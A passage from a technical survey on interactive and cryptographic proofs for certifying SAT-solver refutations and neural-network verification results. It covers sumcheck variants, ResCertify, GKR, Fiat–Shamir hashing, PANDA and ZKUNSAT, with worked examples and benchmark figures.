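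Couillard and colleagues noticed that the solver already passes through these polynomials while it combines two diagrams. Suppose it has to form "u and v", where both diagrams ask about x first. Let u₀ and u₁ be the parts of u below its two exits, and v₀ and v₁ those of v. Before the solver starts, the task stands for the product of the two polynomials, which contains x²:

((1 − x)u₀ + x·u₁)·((1 − x)v₀ + x·v₁)

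The solver then creates a node for x, with the task "u₀ and v₀" at one exit and "u₁ and v₁" at the other. This half-finished diagram stands for

(1 − x)·u₀v₀ + x·u₁v₁

This polynomial is the product with each higher power of x replaced by x, so it has degree 1 in x but still agrees with the product at x = 0 and x = 1. If the solver works level by level, its intermediate states represent all the polynomials the verifier can ask about. The prover records the changes between these states and undoes them one at a time as the questions arrive.

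If the solver takes time T on a circuit with n variables and s gates, the prover needs time proportional to T, and the verifier needs time proportional to n²s. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 4ns/|F|. The library blic, which implements the protocol, uses the integers modulo the prime 2^61 − 1 as the field F. That field is too small to count the satisfying assignments of a formula with more than 60 variables, but proving unsatisfiability this way doesn't require a count. Putting "there exists" in front of every variable turns the formula into a statement whose value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if not, and these values remain distinct modulo any prime.

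Couillard and colleagues tested blic on 172 false statements with alternating quantifiers from a 2022 solver competition. It solved 96 of them within a limit of ten minutes each. Three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87, but the one that solved 98 produced no proofs. Running the prover's side of the protocol took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams. The verifier's time was mostly negligible, and its error probability never exceeded about one in 800 million.

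One test compared blic with PGBDDQ, another solver that uses decision diagrams but writes ordinary logs, on statements about a domino game. For the largest board, blic took 25 seconds to solve the problem and run the prover. It exchanged 132 megabytes with the verifier, which ran for about a second. PGBDDQ took 80 minutes and wrote a log of over 7 gigabytes, which its checker took about an hour and a half to read. Part of this gap comes from programming choices, because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and the log is plain text. The tests also left out a track of the competition whose statements have many variables, where decision diagrams do poorly.

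### Eliminating one variable at a time

No modern SAT solver works with decision diagrams, so Czerner, Esparza and two colleagues turned to resolution, which is closer to what these solvers do. They chose a procedure that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960. It picks a variable x, combines every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", and deletes the clauses that contained either. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was. Once all variables are gone, either no clauses remain and the original formula was satisfiable, or the empty clause remains and the original was unsatisfiable.

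The usual arithmetization doesn't fit this procedure, because the polynomial for the new formula cannot be computed from the polynomial for the old one. Czerner and colleagues therefore use a different set of rules, in which 0 means "satisfied":

- "x" becomes 1 − x, and "not x" becomes x³
- "A or B" becomes A·B
- "A and B" becomes A + B

On inputs of 0 and 1, a clause contributes 1 if the assignment violates it and 0 otherwise, so the polynomial counts the violated clauses. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂) becomes

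(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + x₁³(1 − x₂) + x₂³

To eliminate x from any formula, write its polynomial as A·(1 − x) + B·x³ + C. Here A adds up what remains of the clauses with x once x is removed, B does the same for the clauses with "not x", and C covers the clauses without either. The polynomial after the elimination is

A·B + C

because multiplying out A·B gives one term for each pair of clauses. The verifier can read A, B and C off the coefficients, since the coefficient of x is −A, that of x³ is B, and the constant is A + C. With x instead of x³ for "not x", the coefficient of x would be B − A, and A·B would be impossible to recover.

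In the example, eliminating x₁ produces the clause "x₂ or x₂", with the polynomial (1 − x₂)². A clean-up step removes the repetition by replacing x² with x, and x⁴ and x⁶ with x³. The rule for "not x" uses a cube because of this step. A square would also separate A from B, but the clean-up would replace it with x, just as it replaces the x² that comes from a repeated x.

The procedure thus turns the three clauses into (x₂ or x₂) and (not x₂), then into (x₂) and (not x₂), and finally into one empty clause, whose polynomial is the number 1. The verifier goes through these formulas backwards. It starts with the claim that the last value is 1, and each message from the prover describes the formula one step earlier, with field elements in place of all variables but one. With all values mod 17, a run looks like this:

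| Prover sends | Verifier's check | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x₂ + x₂³ | A·B + C = 1·1 + 0 = 1 | x₂ = 5 | 2 |
| 1 − 2x₂ + x₂² + x₂³ | after clean-up, the value at 5 is 2 | x₂ = 3 | 14 |
| 8 + 2x₁ − 2x₁³ | A·B + C = (−2)(−2) + 10 = 14 | x₁ = 4 | 7 |

Finally, the verifier evaluates the original formula's polynomial at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The result is 6 − 128 + 27 = −95, which is 7 mod 17, so the verifier accepts.

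The intermediate formulas can be exponentially long, but the verifier receives only polynomials in one variable of degree at most 6, however many clauses they summarise. A satisfiable formula leaves no empty clause, so a cheating prover has to begin with a false nonzero value. It succeeds only if a challenge hits one of at most six points in some round. With n(n + 1)/2 rounds, the error is at most 3n(n + 1)/|F|, or about 3 × 10^−15 for 50 variables and a 61-bit prime.

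In sumcheck, a satisfiable formula can look unsatisfiable if the prime divides the number of satisfying assignments. Here, a bad prime can instead make an honest prover fail. The number of empty clauses can be extremely large, and if the prime divides it, the prover gets 0 and cannot convince the verifier. The prover can choose another prime, which doesn't help it cheat, because a number that is nonzero modulo a prime is not zero.

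The prover's time is at most proportional to n²|Φ|, where |Φ| is the length of the resolution proof Φ that the procedure generates. The verifier's time is proportional to n² plus the length of the formula.

Czerner and colleagues tested their tool, icdp, on 108 small unsatisfiable formulas, most of which encode combinatorial puzzles that are hard for SAT solvers. It solved 79 of them within 20 minutes each. A curve fitted to the results puts the prover's total time at 15·t^1.15 seconds, where t is the number of seconds the procedure alone takes, so a 10-second run becomes about three and a half minutes. Memory use grew roughly quadratically, because the prover has to store all the intermediate formulas to go through them in reverse. The verifier took about one ten-thousandth of the time that DRAT-trim, a standard log checker, needed for the same proofs.

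The prover's messages were also short, growing roughly as the fifth root of the log's size. Czerner and colleagues extrapolate that a few kilobytes would be enough for a petabyte proof, but their fitted curve gives about 200 kilobytes, which would still be tiny by comparison.

Kissat, a modern solver, was about 100,000 times faster than icdp's prover on these formulas. DRAT-trim took at most 347 milliseconds to check Kissat's logs, and the interactive verifier took at most 0.2 milliseconds, so interactive verification would save the customer at most about a third of a second. Still, icdp handled formulas with more than 50 variables, whereas Czerner and colleagues estimate that a protocol that builds the truth table could handle at most 33 in 20 minutes.

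### Any resolution proof, with a second prover

Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. They guess the values of variables, and whenever the guesses lead to a contradiction, they derive a clause that rules out the same mistake later. The resulting proofs are much shorter than those of Davis and Putnam's procedure, but they use clauses in no fixed order, so they have no regular step that a single operation on polynomials could reproduce.

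Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, handle such proofs by encoding the whole proof at once. For the three-clause formula, the proof is a list of five clauses:

- Clause 0: x₁ or x₂
- Clause 1: not x₁ or x₂
- Clause 2: not x₂
- Clause 3: x₂, from clauses 0 and 1
- Clause 4: the empty clause, from clauses 2 and 3

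One polynomial takes a clause number in binary and an assignment, and gives the clause's truth value under that assignment. Two others record which earlier clauses each new clause comes from. These polynomials have few variables even when the proof is huge, because numbering a billion clauses takes only 30 bits.

The list is a valid refutation if it starts with the clauses of the formula, contains the empty clause, and derives every new clause from two earlier ones that imply it. The last condition means that no assignment makes both earlier clauses true and the new one false. In the usual arithmetization, where 1 means "true", this condition for clause 3 requires that

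(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₂)(1 − x₂)

is 0 on all 0/1 inputs. This is the polynomial g from the sumcheck example, which makes sense because clauses 0 and 1 imply x₂ exactly when adding "not x₂" to them gives a contradiction.

The protocol, ResCertify, writes all the conditions as expressions that must be zero everywhere. The verifier picks a random point and asks the prover to show that the expressions are zero there. An exchange much like sumcheck reduces this check to checking the value of each of the three encoded polynomials at one random point.

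In sumcheck, the verifier computes the last value itself, but here that would require reading the proof, so it has to ask for the three values. A prover that remembers the conversation could reply with whatever numbers make the final check succeed, so the verifier asks a second prover that cannot communicate with the first. A single prover is enough if the verifier trusts that each of its answers to these questions depends only on the current question.

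The answers must also come from polynomials of degree 1 in each variable, for the same reason that the sumcheck verifier limits the degree of every message. ResCertify tests this by asking extra questions at related points. If a function is far from every such polynomial, one round of the test detects it with probability at least 1/2, and thirty rounds reduce the chance of missing it to at most about one in a billion.

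The provers spend time proportional to |Φ| on the main check and n times as long on the degree test. The verifier's time grows with the length of the formula plus the logarithm of |Φ|.

Czerner, Krauss and colleagues tested the protocol on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, and only 16 exceeded the one-hour limit. The provers took about 150 times as long as picosat, the solver that supplied the proofs. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than the log checker tracecheck, and the messages were about 1,000 times smaller than the proofs. The researchers extrapolate that one second of the verifier's work could replace 40 hours of ordinary checking, but they call this speculative. Neither picosat nor tracecheck is state of the art.

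The implementation leaves out the degree test. It assumes that the answers come from polynomials of the right form and only checks whether those polynomials describe a correct refutation. Czerner and colleagues argue that a user might reasonably accept this if the solver's source code is public, but the measurements do not include the extra work needed for the full guarantee.

They also warn that protocols with several provers can provide safety but not security. A bug may produce a wrong proof, but it is unlikely to adjust later answers to fit earlier ones, so the protocol is a good defence against errors. A dishonest company could make those adjustments, and a verifier cannot tell whether two provers are secretly in contact or whether a supposedly memoryless program is storing information. A user who controls the prover's machine could reset it before each critical question, but a customer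 who sends a formula to someone else's server cannot.

| | Decision diagrams | Davis–Putnam | Any resolution proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provers | 1 | 1 | 2, or 1 without memory |
| Prover's time | T | n²·\|Φ\| | \|Φ\|, plus n·\|Φ\| for the degree test |
| Verifier's time | n²·s | n² + \|φ\| | \|φ\| + log \|Φ\| |
| Measured slowdown of the prover | 2.8 times | about 15 times for a 1-second run | about 150 times, without the degree test |

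In the table, |φ| is the length of the formula, and constant factors are left out of the times.

The method also extends to proofs in which a new clause may follow from many earlier ones in a single step, although nobody has implemented this. It does not yet cover DRAT, the format that most modern solvers use. DRAT allows a solver to add a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, as long as the clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It is an open question whether a single prover can compete with conflict-driven clause learning.

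### When an ordinary log is better

Interactive proofs shift work from the verifier to the prover and increase the total, since the ResCertify provers add more time than they save in checking. A log is therefore the better choice when one party runs both the solver and the checker. Interactive proofs make sense when the two sides have very different resources or when the log is too large to send.

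Interactive verifiers and log checkers both require users to trust only a small amount of code. The verifier in icdp has about 100 lines, and the protocol in blic about 400. For log checkers, Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally also want a proof that the checker is correct, which Marabou's newer checker has. Unlike a log checker, an interactive verifier needs random numbers that the prover cannot predict. Initialising the random number generator with a fixed value could make the verifier worthless, even if the protocol code is unchanged.

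Other people, such as regulators, can also check a log years later with a different program, whereas an interactive transcript convinces only someone who trusts that the challenges were random. For safety claims about a product that thousands of people rely on, this advantage may matter more than the size of the log.

### What network verifiers do

The protocols above apply to claims about networks only if the claims are first translated into Boolean formulas. This may be practical for small binarized networks. In 2021 Yedi Zhang and colleagues built decision diagrams for such networks to count the inputs the networks misclassify, and a library like blic could in principle replace the ordinary diagram library in such a tool. But the digit classifier with 8-bit weights becomes a formula with about 40 million variables, and the largest formula in the ResCertify tests had 250.

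Leading network verifiers avoid this translation and instead use branch-and-bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as the state of the art. The verifier quickly computes approximate limits on the network's output and, like Marabou, splits the problem only when these limits are too imprecise to settle the claim.

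Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs, and its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The claim is that y is never above 1.5. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the claim. The verifier then splits on the first ReLU. If it is on, x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and y ≤ 1. If it is off, x is at most 0, and again y ≤ 1. Both leaves of the tree satisfy the claim, so it is true.

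*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) names CROWN as another bound propagation method. CROWN passes linear functions through the network instead of single numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which proves the claim without any split. Graphics processors can compute such bounds for many parts of the tree at once.

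No published interactive protocol seems to follow this algorithm. In November 2026, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues knew of no protocols designed for automated reasoning except their own group's, and none of those handles branch-and-bound.

A prover running sumcheck over the on/off patterns of the ReLUs can't simply skip the branches that the network verifier has ruled out, because a random challenge can set a ReLU's variable to a value other than 0 or 1. If the variable is set to 3, the ReLU is neither on nor off, and knowing that both branches are safe doesn't give the prover the value it needs. The first message in the sumcheck example was x₁ − x₁², which is 0 at both 0 and 1 but −6 at 3. A competitive protocol would have to encode the network verifier's reasoning, as the other protocols do for their solvers.

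### What a protocol for branch-and-bound would have to encode

At each leaf, the verifier has derived a limit on the output from a set of linear inequalities. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what a checker must confirm about such a derivation. In the example, the lines above the two ReLUs give the inequalities

−x/2 + h₁ ≤ 1/2 and x/2 + h₂ ≤ 1/2

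where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the ReLUs. Giving each a weight of 1 and adding them yields h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The checker confirms that no weight is negative, that the weighted left sides add up to the output, and that the weighted right sides add up to no more than the claimed limit of 1.5.

The second of these conditions is an equation between sums of products, which is ideal for sumcheck. The other two are inequalities, and the elements of a finite field aren't larger or smaller than one another. In the integers mod 17, for example, −6 and 11 are the same element, so it is neither positive nor negative. The prover would have to supply the numbers in binary and show that each bit is 0 or 1, which multiplies the size of the encoding by the number of bits. It would also have to use exact fractions or integers instead of the floating-point arithmetic that real verifiers use. Otherwise an honest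 prover could fail because of a rounding error, much like the 77 leaves that Marabou's checker rejected.

The inequalities also need justification. The line (x + 1)/2 lies above the ReLU only because x is between −1 and 1. Deeper in a network, the limits on a neuron's input come from earlier calculations, and *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that the linear program for each part of the tree needs a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Isac and colleagues justify the limits derived from ReLUs by recording a lemma for each one in Marabou's logs. Each lemma contains the starting limit, the derived limit and its own vector of weights. A protocol would have to check every lemma, including that it relies only on earlier lemmas and is used only in the part of the tree where it holds.

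It would then have to check the splits and leaves of the tree, as Marabou's log checker does. Some verifiers also transfer conclusions between branches. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives inequalities from parts of the tree that the verifier has already ruled out. For example, if turning on both of two ReLUs leads to a contradiction, the verifier can add the inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, where z₁ and z₂ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and use it in the rest of the tree. The protocol would need to confirm that the contradiction did not depend on other splits.

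The protocol can ignore how the verifier chose its splits and the order in which it explored them, because even a badly chosen split is a valid step in a proof. These heuristics account for much of the difference in speed between verifiers.

ResCertify's approach looks like the most promising starting point because all these conditions can be checked locally. One could number the nodes, lemmas and weights, encode the resulting tables as polynomials, and test at a random point whether every condition holds. Marabou's logs for ACAS Xu queries average 302,021 vectors. At roughly 300 weights per vector, the table would have about 90 million entries, which can be numbered with 27 bits. The interactive verifier's work would depend mainly on the size of the network, which has only about 13,000 weights.

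The prover's running time would be a problem at this scale. If an interactive prover were 150 times slower than Marabou, as ResCertify's was compared with picosat, it would need more than two days for a digit-classifier claim that Marabou verifies in 21 minutes. This would save only a log check of 27 minutes, or under five with a minimised log. The figure of 150 comes from a different problem and might not carry over, but an interactive protocol would be worthwhile only for much larger logs. It would also still need a second prover or one without memory, so it would not protect a regulator from a dishonest developer.

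The developer could also treat branch-and-bound as an ordinary program and prove that it ran correctly, without encoding its reasoning. This works for any program, but it proves less, because a network verifier with a bug can run exactly as written and still give the wrong answer. The developer could avoid this by proving that a simple log checker accepted a log. The proof would then depend on the checker's correctness instead of the network verifier's, and the log could stay on the developer's computer.

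## Cryptographic proofs about neural networks and what they certify

Proving that a program ran correctly is far cheaper than adding up a polynomial over every possible input. The prover has already run the program, and only has to show that each step was right. Cryptographers have built such proofs for neural networks, some of which also keep the weights secret. They can support very different claims about the same network. For the earlier example y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), they are:

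- A proof of inference shows that the network gave a particular output on a particular input, for example y = 0.4 for x = 0.4.
- A proof of verification shows that an algorithm such as CROWN analysed the network correctly and reported that y is never above 1.
- The universal claim is that no x between −1 and 1 gives a y above 1.5.

A million proofs of inference do no more to establish a universal claim about a network than a million tests would. A proof that a verification algorithm confirmed the claim does establish it, provided that the algorithm's reasoning is valid for the network's arithmetic. But if the algorithm can't confirm a true claim, the developer has no successful run to prove.

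### Checking a computation layer by layer

Wang presents the GKR protocol as the remedy for the sumcheck prover's enormous running time. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published it in 2008. It applies to circuits arranged in layers, in which every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The verifier starts with a claim about the output, uses sumcheck to turn it into a claim about the layer below, and continues down to the inputs, which it knows.

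Take a circuit with the inputs 2, 3, 1 and 5. Two gates compute 2·3 = 6 and 1·5 = 5, and a third adds the results to give 11. The polynomial V(p) = 6 − p describes the middle layer, because it is 6 at p = 0 and 5 at p = 1. The polynomial W(b, c) = (1 − c)(2 − b) + c(3 + 2b) does the same for the four inputs, with W(0,0) = 2, W(0,1) = 3, W(1,0) = 1 and W(1,1) = 5. With all values mod 17, a run looks like this:

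1. The prover claims that the output is 11 and sends V(p) = 6 − p. The verifier checks that V(0) + V(1) = 11 and draws p = 3, so the new claim is V(3) = 3.
2. For any p, V(p) is the sum of E(p, b)·W(b, 0)·W(b, 1) over b = 0 and b = 1, where E(p, b) = (1 − p)(1 − b) + pb selects the right gate. At p = 3 the prover sends (5b − 2)(2 − b)(3 + 2b). Its values at 0 and 1 are −12 and 15, which add up to 3. The verifier draws b = 4, where the polynomial is −396, or 12 mod 17.
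3. Since E(3, 4) = 18 = 1, the product of W(4, 0) and W(4, 1) must be 12. The prover states that they are 15 and 11, and 15·11 = 165 is indeed 12 mod 17.
4. The prover sends W(4, t) = 15 + 13t, which is 15 at t = 0 and 11 at t = 1. The verifier draws t = 6, where this is 8. It then computes W(4, 6) = 76 from the inputs, which is also 8 mod 17, and accepts.

The verifier could have checked W(4, 0) and W(4, 1) directly in a circuit this small. In a deeper circuit, the number of claims would double at each layer without the last step, which replaces two claims with one claim about a random point on the line through their two points.

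Unlike the sums for a universal claim, which run over inputs, the sums in GKR run over gates. For a circuit with S gates, L layers and n inputs, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a prover time polynomial in S and a verifier time of n times a polynomial in L and log S. These bounds require regular wiring, because the verifier also has to evaluate polynomials that describe which gates are connected.

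Neural networks suit this approach because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices in the usual way takes about a billion multiplications. Each entry of the result is a sum over an index from 0 to 1,023, which has ten bits, so sumcheck needs ten rounds. In each round the prover sends a polynomial of degree 2, which is three numbers, so it sends thirty numbers in total. The verifier also evaluates one polynomial for each matrix, which takes a few million operations.

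### Replacing the questions with a hash

GKR is still an interactive proof, sound against any prover, and its transcript convinces only people who trust how the challenges were chosen. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid this in 1986, using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. The prover takes each challenge from the hash of the claim and all messages so far, instead of waiting for the verifier to send one. It cannot learn the challenge before fixing its message, and changing the message also changes the challenge. Anyone who later reads the transcript can recompute the hashes and do the verifier's checks.

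A cheating prover can now discard any message that leads to an unlucky challenge and try another, without limit. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, a 40-bit field was large enough for interactive sumcheck. With polynomials of degree 10, which is typical, a false claim in one round goes undetected with a probability of about one in 100 billion. A graphics card can try that many messages in minutes, so hashed proofs need much larger fields.

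Short proofs of false claims exist in such a system, but finding them should be infeasible. Cryptographers therefore call it an argument instead of a proof, and a hashed transcript is not a short certificate in the sense of NP. Trust in the hash rests partly on experience. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to build, for any given hash function, a circuit for which a cheating prover can get a false output accepted in hashed GKR. These circuits compute the hash function internally and look nothing like ordinary programs, but a developer who chooses the network also chooses the circuit, and might choose a vulnerable one.

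The verifier's last step is also a problem if the circuit's inputs include secret weights or an enormous log. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a polynomial commitment for this. The prover encodes the data as a polynomial and publishes a short commitment to it before learning the challenges. When the verifier needs the polynomial's value at a random point, the prover gives the value and proves that it matches the commitment.

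A commitment replaces the second prover in ResCertify, the protocol for resolution proofs. This prevents even a single prover that remembers everything from adapting its answers, as long as it cannot find a second polynomial with the same commitment. One can combine GKR, a hash function and a commitment to build a succinct argument, which is short and quick to check even when the computation was long. If the argument also reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, it is zero-knowledge.

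### What one inference costs to prove

A customer may want to check that a company answered with the model it advertised rather than a smaller one. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Qu and colleagues reported that their system zkGPT could prove a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, compared with a fraction of a second to run the model itself. DeepProve, from 2026, also covers complete language-model inferences.

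Much of the difficulty comes from rounding, because a finite field has neither fractions nor an order. As is usual, Zhong and colleagues multiply each number by a scale and keep an integer. At a scale of 100, 0.73 and 0.31 become 73 and 31. Their product is 2,263 at a scale of 10,000, so the prover must divide by 100 and round down. It claims a result of 22 with a remainder of 63, and the verifier checks that 2,263 = 100·22 + 63. A dishonest prover could claim a result of 5, since 2,263 = 100·5 + 1,763, so the prover must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 99.

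The prover can provide this with a lookup argument, which shows that every number in a private list appears in a public table. For the list 63, 5, 63 and the table 0, 1, …, 99, it relies on the identity

1/(X − 63) + 1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 63) = 2/(X − 63) + 1/(X − 5)

The left side has one fraction for each list entry. The right side has one fraction for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry occurs in the list. The prover commits to the list and to these counts, the hash supplies a random X, and GKR checks both sums. A remainder of 1,763 would add a fraction on the left that no table entry can match. The same method can check an activation function, using a table of inputs and their outputs.

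These proofs concern the rounded computation and don't directly show how close its result is to the exact one. In 2026 Bitan and colleagues therefore developed a version of sumcheck for approximate real and complex numbers, which Das and colleagues extended to GKR. The verifier in the extended protocol accepts an output y if y is within Δ₀ of the exact value C(x), and almost certainly rejects it if the error exceeds a larger threshold Δ. If the error is between Δ₀ and Δ, the verifier may accept or reject.

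Allowing small errors gives a cheating prover room to hide a large one. Suppose eight values add up to 40 and the prover claims 48. It can pretend that each value is 1 larger. After three rounds of sumcheck only one value remains, and the prover's version of it is off by 1. A verifier working in a finite field would reject this, but one that tolerates errors of 1 would accept. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backwards from the last check, so that an output error above Δ almost certainly leaves an error above the tolerance at every later step. The honest prover then has to be much more accurate than Δ, and the extra bits of precision it needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

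Points such as 3 and 5 are also unsuitable as challenges, because their powers grow quickly and magnify errors. Das and colleagues use complex numbers at distance 1 from zero, whose powers stay at that distance. GKR's method for merging two claims fails here, because points on the line between two such numbers generally have a different distance from zero. Das and colleagues instead add the claims together with a random weight.

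This method could detect when the networks that Szász and colleagues built to misbehave under certain rounding do so. If rounding makes such a network switch its answer, the output is far from the exact one, and the verifier will probably reject it whatever the prover does. However, the protocol handles additions and multiplications but not ReLUs, which would need a further step. Das and colleagues also report asymptotic bounds instead of running times.

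### PANDA

Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, proves that bounds from CROWN are correct without revealing the weights. CROWN goes through the layers in order, finding limits on each neuron's input and bounding the activation function between those limits with one straight line above it and one below. It uses these lines to bound the neurons of later layers. The result is a linear function of the pixels that, within the region, is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, such as the score for 3 minus the score for 7. This function is largest when every pixel with a positive coefficient is as bright as allowed and every pixel with a negative one is as dark as allowed. If that maximum is below 0, the network does not classify any image in the region as a 3.

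The developer first runs CROWN without any cryptography, then commits to the weights and all intermediate results. A version of sumcheck for matrices confirms the multiplications. Lookup arguments confirm which coefficients are positive, which matters because a negative coefficient turns an upper bound into a lower one. The prover only has to show that the final lines are valid, not that CROWN's search procedure ran as intended.

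Linear bounds on a ReLU are easy to check. If the input x is between −1 and 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The verifier checks that this line equals the ReLU's output at both ends of the interval, which is 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. Since the ReLU's graph never bends downwards, the line lies on or above it between those points. The lower line goes through the origin with slope a, and the verifier confirms that a is 0 or 1 by checking that a(a − 1) = 0.

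Some networks use S-shaped functions instead, such as tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Consider the line 0.36z + 0.41 as an upper bound on tanh(z) for z between −2 and 2. The gap between line and curve can be smallest only at an endpoint or where both have the same slope. The slope of tanh rises until z = 0 and then falls, so it is 0.36 at exactly two points, z ≈ −1.10 and z ≈ 1.10. Four comparisons are therefore enough:

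| z | Line | tanh(z) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.31 | −0.96 |
| −1.10 | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

The line 0.36z + 0.40 also passes at both endpoints, but it falls just below the curve at z = 1.10, so checking only the endpoints would not be enough.

The two points with matching slopes can also lie outside the interval, where the line doesn't have to stay above the curve. A proof that said which of them were inside would reveal something about the secret limits. Zhong and colleagues use conditions that are the same in every case. For an upper line h, the left point z₁ must satisfy h(z₁) ≥ tanh(z₁), and the right point z₂ must satisfy

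(u − z₂)·(h(z₂) − tanh(z₂)) ≥ 0

where u is the upper end of the interval. If z₂ is below u, this requires the line to be at least as high as the curve at z₂. These conditions can reject some valid lines, but never the ones CROWN chooses.

The largest networks in the tests recognise handwritten digits and have 2.9 million parameters. Zhong and colleagues measured these average times on a single processor core:

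| Network, with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer | CROWN alone | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 layers, ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| 4 layers, tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

FairProof, a 2024 system for the same kind of claim, goes through every on/off combination of the ReLUs and handles networks with only about 100 parameters. PANDA is a large advance, but it saves the verifier no time. A regulator with access to the weights could run CROWN on the four-layer ReLU network in under half a second, about twenty times faster than checking the proof. The only benefit is keeping the weights secret, which the tested program doesn't do yet because it leaves out the zero-knowledge parts. Zhong and colleagues expect those parts to slow the prover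 by a small constant factor, and they warn against using the tested program with confidential weights.

### What a PANDA proof leaves open

Each proof covers the small region around one image. At 226 seconds per image, one processor core would need 157 days to cover the 60,000 images in the standard digit training set. A developer could try many images and publish only the successful proofs, so a regulator should choose the images itself.

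Because CROWN's bounds are approximate, PANDA can fail on true claims. Suppose two ReLUs both receive x, again between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. It is always 0, so the claim that it never exceeds 0.25 is true. CROWN replaces the first ReLU with its upper line (x + 1)/2 and the second with a lower line ax. The resulting bound is

(x + 1)/2 − ax

For any slope a between 0 and 1, this bound is at least 0.5 somewhere in the interval, so it doesn't prove the claim. Branch-and-bound would prove the claim with one split, since the output is x − x = 0 when both ReLUs are on and 0 − 0 = 0 when both are off. One could extend PANDA to branch-and-bound by proving the bounds for every leaf of the search tree, but at 226 seconds per leaf, 1,000 leaves would take about 63 hours. Zhong and colleagues tested only images that CROWN had already certified, so their results don't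 show how often CROWN fails to prove a true claim.

Rounding can also make PANDA accept a bound that exceeds the limit. At a scale of 100, an upper bound of 1.509 rounds down to 1.50 and appears to satisfy a limit of 1.5. Such errors can build up over many layers, and Zhong and colleagues have no proof that they stay harmless, even for the network with rounded weights. When they measured how far rounding shifted the bounds, the average shift was at most 0.03% for the ReLU networks that recognise digits, but 6.3% for the largest tanh network. Azkaban, another system from 2026, keeps track of rounding so that its bounds remain valid, but it takes longer and produces much larger proofs.

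Even a flawless proof about a committed network does not show that the developer runs that network. Proofs of inference could show this if they used the same commitment, because each answer would then come with evidence that the certified weights produced it. Both kinds of proof would also have to describe the same rounded arithmetic.

### Proofs that a refutation is correct

Proofs about complete search are older than PANDA. In 2022, Ning Luo, Timos Antonopoulos and Ruzica Piskac, who later worked on PANDA, published ZKUNSAT with three colleagues. The system proves that a secret formula is unsatisfiable, for example one that describes errors in a company's unpublished program. The prover needs an ordinary resolution proof, but the verifier learns only its dimensions, such as the number of steps.

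ZKUNSAT represents a clause as a polynomial whose roots stand for its literals. In the three-clause example from the sumcheck protocol, let 1 stand for x₁, 2 for "not x₁" and 3 for x₂. The clause "x₁ or x₂" becomes (X − 1)(X − 3), and "not x₁ or x₂" becomes (X − 2)(X − 3). Resolution combines them into x₂, or X − 3. The verifier checks this step by confirming that the two original polynomials are (X − 1) and (X − 2) times the new one. Checking at a random X is enough. At X = 10, for example, the polynomials are 63 = 9·7 and 56 = 8·7. If one clause has further literals that the other lacks, the prover first adds them to the other, which only weakens it.

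In ZKUNSAT the verifier's work still grows with the length of the refutation. Succinct arguments can avoid this. zkPi, from 2024, produces them for Lean proofs, and the same idea would work for a solver's log. The customer could then check a few megabytes instead of terabytes, but the company would still have to find the refutation, store it and process every step with cryptography. If that processing takes 500 times as long as an ordinary check, roughly PANDA's overhead relative to CROWN, a Marabou log that takes five minutes to check would take about 42 hours to prove.

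If every known refutation is too long to compute, the prover has no refutation to compress into a succinct argument. The prover could instead apply the hash directly to sumcheck, which needs no refutation. This would produce a short file that supports the universal claim itself, but the prover would still need exponential time.

### What a forger would have to break

Unlike interactive proofs, succinct arguments are sound only if some problem is too hard for the prover to solve. PANDA's commitments depend on elliptic curves, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point G by a number k is easy, but the discrete logarithm problem, finding k from G and kG, appears to be very hard.

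A prover can commit to two numbers a and b by publishing the point aG + bH, provided nobody knows how G and H are related. If the prover discovers that H = 5G, it can find different pairs with the same commitment. For example, 2 and 3 give 2G + 15G = 17G, and 7 and 2 give 7G + 10G = 17G. The prover could publish 17G and later use whichever pair suits the verifier's question. This could let it get PANDA's verifier to accept a false robustness claim.

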